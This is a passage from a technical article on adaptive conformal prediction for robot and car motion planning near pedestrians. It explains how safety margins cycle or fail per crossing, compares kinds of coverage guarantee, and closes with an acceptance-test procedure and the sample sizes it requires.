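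Some of these collisions were due more to the test than to the planner. When the prediction region became infinite, the robot stopped, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The pedestrians were recordings of people who had never seen the robot, so they didn't walk around it as real pedestrians usually would. The test also used only one scene, with the same start and goal each time. A 2 m target for the average distance still allows brief, very close encounters, and even in the successful runs the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 m of someone.

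### How margins start to cycle

When people react to the margin, an adaptive robot can alternate between retreating and approaching. Suppose the pedestrian walks straight ahead, as forecast, whenever the car's margin is at least 0.7 m. At smaller margins, she jumps aside and the forecast misses. The car uses the proportional update with a 10% target and η = 0.1 m.

At 0.69 m the forecast misses, and the margin rises to 0.78 m. She now walks straight, so each step is a hit and removes 1 cm. After nine hits the margin is back at 0.69 m, and she jumps aside again. The miss rate is exactly 10%, as intended, and every miss happens when the car is at its closest. Holding the margin at 0.7 m would have caused no misses, but the update shrinks the margin after every hit, which brings the car closer.

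Delay makes the swings much larger. If the car learns about each miss ten steps late, it keeps approaching in the meantime, then continues to receive reports of earlier misses after it has begun to retreat.

| Learning rate η | Delay | Range of the margin | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 step | 0.69–0.78 m | 10 steps |
| 0.1 m | 10 steps | 0.60–1.59 m | 110 steps |
| 0.01 m | 10 steps | 0.69–0.79 m | 110 steps |

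At 20 steps per second, the car in the second row would retreat by a metre and return every 5.5 seconds. The miss rate is 10% in all three rows, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Engineers should plot the margin over time as well.

A smaller learning rate reduces the swings but slows the response to real changes. If the pedestrian suddenly needs 30 cm more margin, the car adds it after 4 misses with η = 0.1 m and after 34 with η = 0.01 m. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent error. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off for their update, where a high learning rate can make the regions alternate between too large and too small.

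If the margin is computed from stored errors, a short window can also cause cycles. At 20 steps per second, a window of 30 errors covers 1.5 seconds. One large error can raise the margin for that long, and the car retreats. The pedestrian then walks undisturbed, the window fills with small errors, and the margin drops as soon as the large error leaves the window. The car has recalibrated on how she walks when it is far away, which repeats the mistake from the first worked example every few seconds. In a window of 300 errors, a single large one moves a 90% margin by at most one rank, but a window that long also keeps errors from situations that have passed.

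A lower limit on the margin can stop the cycle. CoCoNav uses a lower limit of zero. When the calculated margin is negative, the planner uses zero, but the update continues with the negative value. The planner's margin is never smaller than the calculated one, so the robot can't have more real misses than the update counts. This is also true for any other lower limit, and for a planner margin that grows as soon as the calculated one does but shrinks more slowly. In the example, a lower limit of 0.75 m would keep the pedestrian walking straight. The calculated margin may then fall well below 0.75 m, so the car would take longer to widen its margin if she started to need more than 0.75 m.

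### When no plan fits the margin

An upper limit on the margin prevents infinite regions. Dixit and colleagues set it to the largest error that is physically possible. For a pedestrian whose velocity differs from the forecast by at most 3 m/s, the limit is 15 cm after one step of 0.05 seconds and 1.5 m after ten steps. This limit doesn't weaken the guarantee, since no error can exceed it, but a lower limit might.

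Dixit and colleagues also keep the working level between 0 and 1, which is riskier. In our example, a miss at a level of 0.01 should lower it to −0.035. Resetting it to zero lets the robot shrink its margin seven hits sooner, and the sum in the proof no longer works out. A better approach is to limit the margin and let the level go negative. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) does this, but has to assume that the controller can always enforce the maximum margin.

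That assumption is about the robot and the street. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) likewise treats it as a property of the controller that engineers have to verify separately. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) proves that if its planner has a plan at the start, it always has one. The proof relies on the set of safe positions for each future moment only growing during the run, which keeps the old plan valid. An adaptive margin can grow after a miss, which can shrink this set, so the proof doesn't apply to planners with adaptive margins.

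In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) lower the confidence level until a path exists. This keeps the robot moving but reduces protection when space is tight. An engineer who uses this method should at least set a confidence level below which the robot stops.

A robot can also switch to a backup controller. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, on a simulated highway with 50 other cars. The car normally followed a fast policy and switched to a cautious one when the forecast distance to other cars, adjusted for the current margin, became too small. They trained both policies at speeds of up to 30 m/s and then allowed up to 40 m/s. The fast policy alone drove for an average of 19.4 seconds before a collision or the 40-second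 limit, and the switching policy for 37.8 seconds. The switching policy lasted longer mostly because it drove more slowly, at 23.9 instead of 35.1 m/s.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also switches between a task controller and a safe one and becomes more cautious after errors in its estimate of safety. In both methods, the backup has to take over while it can still prevent a collision. The backup can also become part of a cycle if people step forward whenever the car brakes.

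### Predicting the margin from the situation

All these updates increase the margin only after a miss. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how much margin the situation requires. The robot uses a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the robot is safe. A filter changes the robot's commands if they would violate the barrier condition, which limits how fast this value may fall. The margin allows for errors in predicting that condition.

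Before deployment, the researchers simulate many encounters and calculate margins with conformal risk control, which here limits the average amount by which the error exceeds the margin rather than how often it does. They then train a small neural network to predict the margin from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them and the predicted barrier value. During a run, the network computes a new margin at every step, but it doesn't learn from observed errors.

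The robot's influence therefore remains a problem. The simulated people follow a model trained on pedestrian recordings without robots, and the robot follows a different policy during calibration than in deployment. The theorem accounts for these differences with a total variation term β, which Gonzales and colleagues say is hard to compute but probably small if the shift is gradual. To get a failure probability of 1% per step from an average loss of 0.01, the robot has to add (0.01 + β)/0.01 to its margin. This is 1 without any shift, and each increase of 0.01 in β adds another 1.

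The simulations with several pedestrians, 500 runs per method, gave these results:

| Method | Collisions | Violations of the safety constraint | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function without a margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin predicted at each step | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

With a predicted margin, the robot collided far less often than with the plain filter and reached its goal much more often than with a fixed margin. But more than half the runs still violated the safety constraint, so the low collision rate doesn't confirm the theorem.

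An engineer could combine this approach with feedback from observed misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their integral term keeps the long-run miss rate on target with any forecast of the next margin, as long as the forecasts stay within fixed limits. A network like the one by Gonzales and colleagues, retrained to predict distances, could provide that forecast. The robot would then slow down before a difficult encounter and still correct for the network's errors.

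## What long-run coverage says about the safety of one episode

Adaptive conformal prediction limits how many forecasts miss over thousands of time steps. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car is exposed to only about 50 of them, so what matters to her is the chance of a miss in that short stretch. Engineers can use the phrase "90% coverage" for at least four different guarantees:

| Guarantee | What it means | Typical method |
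|---|---|---|
| Long-run step coverage | Over many steps, about 10% of forecasts miss | Adaptive update after every step |
| Per-step coverage | At any given step, the forecast misses with a probability of at most 10% | Calibration on the errors at that step |
| Episode coverage | A crossing has at most a 10% chance of containing any miss | Calibration on the largest error in each crossing |
| Long-run episode coverage | Over many crossings, about 10% contain a miss | Adaptive update after every crossing |

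Only episode coverage limits the chance of any miss in one crossing. It implies per-step coverage, because a miss at any step is a miss in the crossing, but the reverse isn't true. If each of 50 forecasts independently has a 10% chance of missing, only about 0.5% of crossings (0.9⁵⁰) have no miss.

Long-run step coverage is weaker still. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for time series, notes that long-run coverage does not imply coverage at each step, in every short window, or of a whole forecast path. Dixit and colleagues aim to satisfy the safety constraint with probability at least 1 − δ at every step, but their theorem bounds only the average of these probabilities over time. Over ten steps, that average is 90% if the constraint is certain to hold at the first nine and certain to fail at the tenth.

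Even episode coverage may not be enough for a company with many cars. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) points out that the failures behind such a guarantee can be correlated, so the guarantee may reassure an individual user, who rarely encounters several failures, more than the operator of a large fleet. For example, a 10% chance of a miss in each crossing could mean that every crossing has a miss on one day in ten and none does on the other days.

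### The same 90% with every miss at close range

Suppose each crossing has 50 steps and the car is close to the pedestrian only in the last five. In one sequence of crossings, 10% of forecasts miss, at random steps. On average, there are then five misses per crossing, but only one close-range miss every two crossings.

The other sequence comes from the proportional update, which adds 9 cm to the margin after a miss and removes 1 cm after a hit. The margin starts at 0.65 m. For 45 steps the pedestrian is far away and easy to forecast, so every forecast holds and the margin shrinks to 0.20 m. She then steps aside, and the forecasts are off by 0.60 m for the last five steps. The margins at these steps are 0.20, 0.29, 0.38, 0.47 and 0.56 m, so all five forecasts miss. The fifth miss brings the margin back to 0.65 m, and the next crossing goes the same way.

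Both sequences have 90% coverage, but in the second, every close-range forecast misses. This pattern can continue forever without violating the update's guarantee, because hits on the easy steps in each crossing offset misses on the dangerous ones.

Misses also tend to cluster in real data. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a miss was far more likely than the nominal 10% the day after another miss, though slow changes such as the seasons explain part of this. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another and the overall rate stays at 10%, about half of all 50-step crossings have no miss, compared with 0.5% when misses are independent. Clustering therefore leaves more crossings without a miss but makes the others worse, because their misses come in runs averaging ten steps.

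### Meeting the average with useless regions

A method can reach 90% coverage without learning anything about the pedestrian. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe how. The trick is to predict, 90% of the time, a region that contains every possible outcome and, the other 10% of the time, an empty region. A car using these regions would find no path at nine steps out of ten and would ignore the pedestrian at the other.

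Adaptive conformal prediction can end up doing something similar by itself. When Bastani and colleagues gave it stock market data sorted from the smallest forecast error to the largest, on most days it predicted a region containing every possible outcome. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) makes the same objection to average coverage in robotics, and adds that a single margin doesn't help a planner choose between a path through familiar conditions and one through unfamiliar ones.

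One way to rule out the trick is to measure regret as well as coverage. Regret is the loss from the method's margins minus the loss from the best fixed margin in hindsight. As before, for a 90% target, a metre too little adds nine times as much loss as a metre too much. Alternating between empty and unlimited regions has high regret.

Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage, however. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, construct an example with no regret and zero coverage. With a 90% target, for instance, the errors could alternate between 0.5 and 1 m while the margins alternate between 0.48 and 0.98 m. Every forecast then misses by 2 cm, yet the loss is lower than that of any fixed margin, because the best fixed margin is 1 m, which is 50 cm too large half the time. An engineer therefore has to check both coverage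 and the size of the regions.

### Thirteen misses in 100 steps

With target δ, initial level α(1) and learning rate γ, the last section's bound for T steps is

number of misses ≤ Tδ + 1 + α(1)/γ.

For a target and initial level of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 steps, the limit is 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 misses, or a miss rate of 13%. This is only three percentage points above the target, but the safety of a crossing depends on whether there is any miss at all.

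Because the limit holds for every sequence, it also holds for the expected number of misses. Every crossing with a miss has at least one, so the probability of any miss can't exceed the expected number:

P(at least one miss) ≤ E[number of misses] ≤ Tδ + 1 + α(1)/γ.

The bound is informative about this probability only if its right-hand side is below 1. For any target above zero, the right-hand side is always above 1, whatever the learning rate and however short the crossing, so the bound alone can't certify an episode. A tighter proof wouldn't change this, because the update responds only to misses that have already happened and can't rule out the first one as long as the margin is finite.

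Lowering the target miss rate to 0.2% helps in the long run. A 50-step crossing then has about 0.1 misses on average over a long deployment, so at most about 10% of crossings contain a miss. However, the planner needs at least 499 stored errors, about ten crossings' worth, to compute a finite margin. The bound for any one crossing is still above 1.

To get a guarantee for one new run, engineers have to assume something about where the run comes from. *When World Models Lie* (2026) assumes that the run is exchangeable with earlier calibration runs, and combines an adaptive margin with an upper limit calibrated on those runs. Its theorem then bounds, with high probability, the share of steps in the new run that have a miss. With a 10% target, a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 steps, the bound is 29% plus a chosen tolerance. The bound applies to a single run, but it allows many misses, and a change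 of policy can destroy the exchangeability it depends on.

### Why forcing the average can unsettle each step

The update keeps the number of misses closer to the target than chance alone would. If 1,000 forecasts each miss independently with a probability of exactly 10%, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 9.5 and exceeds the update's limit of 103 in more than a third of cases. To stay within the limit, the update has to widen the margin when chance produces too many misses, even though nothing about the pedestrians has changed. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines how much larger the regions have to be for this reason alone.

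In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) require the miss rate after T steps to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target for every possible data sequence. They then measure how far this requirement moves coverage at each step from 90% when the data are in fact independent and identically distributed.

If β is at most 1/2, a method can satisfy the requirement and still have per-step errors of the same order as those of ordinary conformal prediction, which add up to about √T over T steps. If β is above 1/2, the errors must add up to at least order T^β. The usual update with a constant learning rate has β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating however much data it receives. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible rates with a method that uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

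Their comparison suggests that a car with a well-tested fixed margin could lose some per-step reliability by adjusting that margin after every forecast hit or miss, though it doesn't cover pedestrians who react to the margin.

### Carrying the level from one crossing to the next

A planner can reset its working level before each crossing or carry it over from the last one. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* recommends carrying it over when successive tasks share a source of error, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. It describes the result as a soft guarantee over the whole deployment rather than for a single task.

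Over 20 crossings of 50 steps each, carrying the level over from one crossing to the next lowers the limit on total misses from 160 to 103. The limit is 160 when the level resets to 0.1 at the start of each crossing, because each crossing can then have up to 8 misses.

However, the limit for one particular crossing gets worse. A long series of hits can raise the level to as much as 1.05 before the crossing begins, which raises the bound to 5 + 1 + 21 = 27 misses in 50 steps. The car then enters the crossing with a small margin because the previous crossings went well.

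The planner can avoid this problem by resetting the level to 0.1 at the start of a crossing if it is higher, and otherwise leaving it unchanged. Lowering the level can only reduce the number of misses that the bound allows, so the limits of 8 misses in any crossing and 103 in all 20 now both hold, although a miss is still possible in the next crossing.

### One update per crossing

Engineers can also apply the adaptive update to whole crossings. The car keeps its margin fixed during a crossing, then checks whether the largest forecast error exceeded it. If it did, the crossing counts as one miss. Either way, the level changes once, before the next crossing.

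With the numbers used above, the same proof now shows that at most 13 of 100 crossings, or 103 of 1,000, contain a miss. This holds however strongly people react to the car, and even if they learn from earlier encounters. The method by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guarantees coverage for each new policy, but it requires a limit on how sensitive people's reactions are.

But for the next crossing alone, the bound is 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 bad crossings out of one, so it doesn't limit the risk. A crossing picked at random from the 1,000 would have at most a 10.3% chance of being bad, but the next crossing isn't picked at random, since its margin depends on what has just happened. If pedestrians react badly whenever the margin falls below 0.7 m, the car can repeat a cycle of nine good crossings followed by a bad one. An engineer who knew the current margin could predict which pedestrian would be affected.

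Updating once per crossing is also slow. A car that makes 100 crossings a day gets 100 updates, compared with 5,000 if it updates at every step. If the level falls below zero, the margin is infinite for a whole crossing, so the car has to wait or take another route.

### Coverage in every time window

Some methods aim for good coverage over every stretch of a run as well as over the full run. The ordinary update already has a guarantee of this kind. Huang and colleagues prove it for updates that change the margin directly, in work that uses conformal prediction to switch between a fast and a cautious driving policy. With errors of up to 1 m and a learning rate of 0.1 m, any window of W steps has at most 0.1W + 11 misses.

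This bound is useful for long windows. It allows 111 misses in 1,000 steps, but it also allows 13 in a window of 20 steps and all five in the five close steps of the earlier example. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) derives similar bounds for forecasts several steps ahead and warns that they may be uninformative for windows of a fixed length.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for sudden changes. At every step, the method starts a new copy of the update with a limited lifetime. The margin is an average over the active copies, with more weight on those that have recently done well. A copy that started after a change doesn't have to unlearn the old situation.

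The method has low regret in every window of every length. Proving coverage in every window also requires assumptions about the errors, including that their true quantile changes little within the window. Even under these assumptions, the bound on the deviation from target coverage shrinks at best as the inverse fourth root of the window's length, ignoring constants. Reducing that bound to 10 percentage points would take about 10,000 steps, or more than eight minutes at 20 steps per second.

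Bhatnagar and colleagues also measured coverage in the worst 20-step window of each of 4,227 daily time series, against a 90% target. With one of the forecasting models, coverage in that window differed from the target by an average of 47 percentage points for ordinary conformal prediction and 21 for their method. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so most of these deviations must be shortfalls. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated method will have windows with four or five misses out of 20. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* uses the same measure with windows of 100 and 250 steps, because overall coverage can hide clusters of misses. Engineers can compute it from a robot's logs, with a window that should be about as long as the dangerous part of an encounter.

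Regret has a further problem when people react to the robot. Take the pedestrian from the last section who walks straight if the margin is at least 0.7 m and jumps aside if it is smaller. Suppose that the forecast error is zero when she walks straight and 1 m when she jumps. The update ends up with nine hits for every miss, so the log contains nine errors of zero for every error of 1 m. On this log, a fixed margin of m metres, up to 1 m, has a loss of

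9m + 9(1 − m) = 9,

whatever m is. In hindsight, a margin of zero looks exactly as good as one of 0.7 m. If the car had really kept a margin of zero, she would have jumped aside every time. At 0.7 m she would never have done so. Regret compares margins on errors that a different margin produced, so low regret in every window doesn't show that the car chose a good one.

### Coverage for each kind of situation

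Coverage by group addresses the close-range problem more directly. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, note that a method with a 10% target miss rate can miss a group every time if that group makes up 10% of the data, as the five close steps out of 50 do.

If the groups don't overlap, the simplest solution is to run a separate copy of the update for each. In the earlier example, the margin for close steps then settles between 0.59 and 0.68 m, and one close forecast in ten misses, or one every two crossings instead of five per crossing. The ordinary bound applies to each copy, so at most 111 forecasts can miss in 1,000 close steps (200 crossings), whereas all 1,000 could miss with a single shared update.

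Separate copies are awkward when groups overlap, for example if the pedestrian is both close and a child. Ramalingam and colleagues instead give each group its own contribution to the margin and add up those of all the groups that apply. Every contribution in the sum grows after a miss and shrinks after a hit.

Bharti and colleagues developed a version that needs no learning rate and has a bound that can be computed for a particular deployment. For two groups and errors of up to 1 m, the bound on the miss rate is 16.7% over 1,000 close steps out of 10,000. Over the five close steps of the first crossing, it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In one of their simulations with 50 groups and 50,000 steps, where the rarest groups appeared in 5% of steps, their method kept every group within 3 percentage points of its target. A method that controls only the overall average reached at most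 70% in the worst group.

These guarantees hold for any sequence of errors, including errors caused by people reacting to the robot. But the planner has to determine which groups apply before it chooses the margin, and the guarantee by Ramalingam and colleagues excludes groups that depend on the current margin. Moments when a pedestrian is already within 5 m form a valid group, even if earlier margins brought the car that close. Moments when the new plan passes within 1 m of the pedestrian don't, because the plan depends on the current margin. Encounters that end in a near miss are also excluded, because the outcome isn't known when the planner chooses the margin.

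Bastani and colleagues require 90% coverage separately for each size of margin, which rules out alternating between empty and unlimited regions. In their stock market tests, the method kept its coverage in 20 overlapping groups where the standard adaptive update failed to. Their proof assumes that the distribution of the next error is fixed before the method randomly draws its margin, but a pedestrian may react to the margin the car actually keeps. With the pedestrian who jumps aside when the margin is below 0.7 m, coverage is 0% at smaller margins and 100% at larger ones, so no method can provide 90% at each margin.

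Group coverage is the most useful of these additions for a robot, because it stops high coverage on easy steps from offsetting low coverage on dangerous ones. But it is still a long-run average within each group, and in the example half of all crossings have a miss at close range.

### An acceptance test

Engineers can learn more about a single crossing by testing whole crossings under the policy they intend to deploy:

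1. Freeze the forecaster, the margin rule, the planner and the fallback. An adaptive margin is allowed if it starts every crossing from the same state, because the update rule is then part of a fixed policy.
2. Decide in advance how many runs to make, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable.
3. Use fresh episodes that played no part in training, calibration or the choice of policy. The people or vehicles in them must be able to react to the robot.
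4. Count every run, including those in which the planner found no path, the robot stalled or a safety driver took over.
5. Report forecast misses, violations of the minimum distance and collisions separately, each with a confidence bound.

Leaving out infeasible runs can make a planner look much safer than it is, as in the drone test with the frisbee. Leaving out stalled runs would hide deadlocks like those in Binny and Dixit's simulation.

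Misses and collisions need to be reported separately because they are only loosely related. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues plot one curve for the share of runs inside the predicted region and another for the share that stayed safe.

With no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 200 runs this is about 1.5%. The table shows how many runs it takes to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

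| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A few hundred runs are enough to check a 10% limit on crossings with a miss, if the true rate is well below 10%. In the check described earlier, which allows 16 misses in 250 crossings, a car with a true miss rate of 5% passes nearly nine times in ten. A car with a true rate of 8% passes only about one time in five, even though it meets the 10% limit.

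The same number of runs proves very little about collisions. A car that makes 100 crossings a day and collides in 1.5% of them would average 1.5 collisions a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 crossings without a collision, and even that rate would mean a collision about every ten days. Simulation can supply that many runs if the simulated people react realistically.

These sample sizes assume independent runs. If 20 commuters each cross ten times and each behaves the same way every time, the 200 runs contain only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to about 14%. Rare situations also need their own count. If one crossing in ten involves a close encounter, engineers need about 3,000 crossings to collect 299 close encounters, unless they stage them.

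If the engineers adjust the policy after a failed test, they need fresh episodes for the next one. Even with fresh episodes, each extra test gives a policy that should fail another chance to pass. A policy whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so a team that tries ten such policies has up to a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can allow each of the ten tests a 0.5% risk. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 528 runs without a failure instead of 299.

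The result applies only to the policy that passed, so if the company later shrinks the margin because the test went well, it needs to test again. People's reactions can also change over time, so the company should keep counting misses per crossing after deployment.
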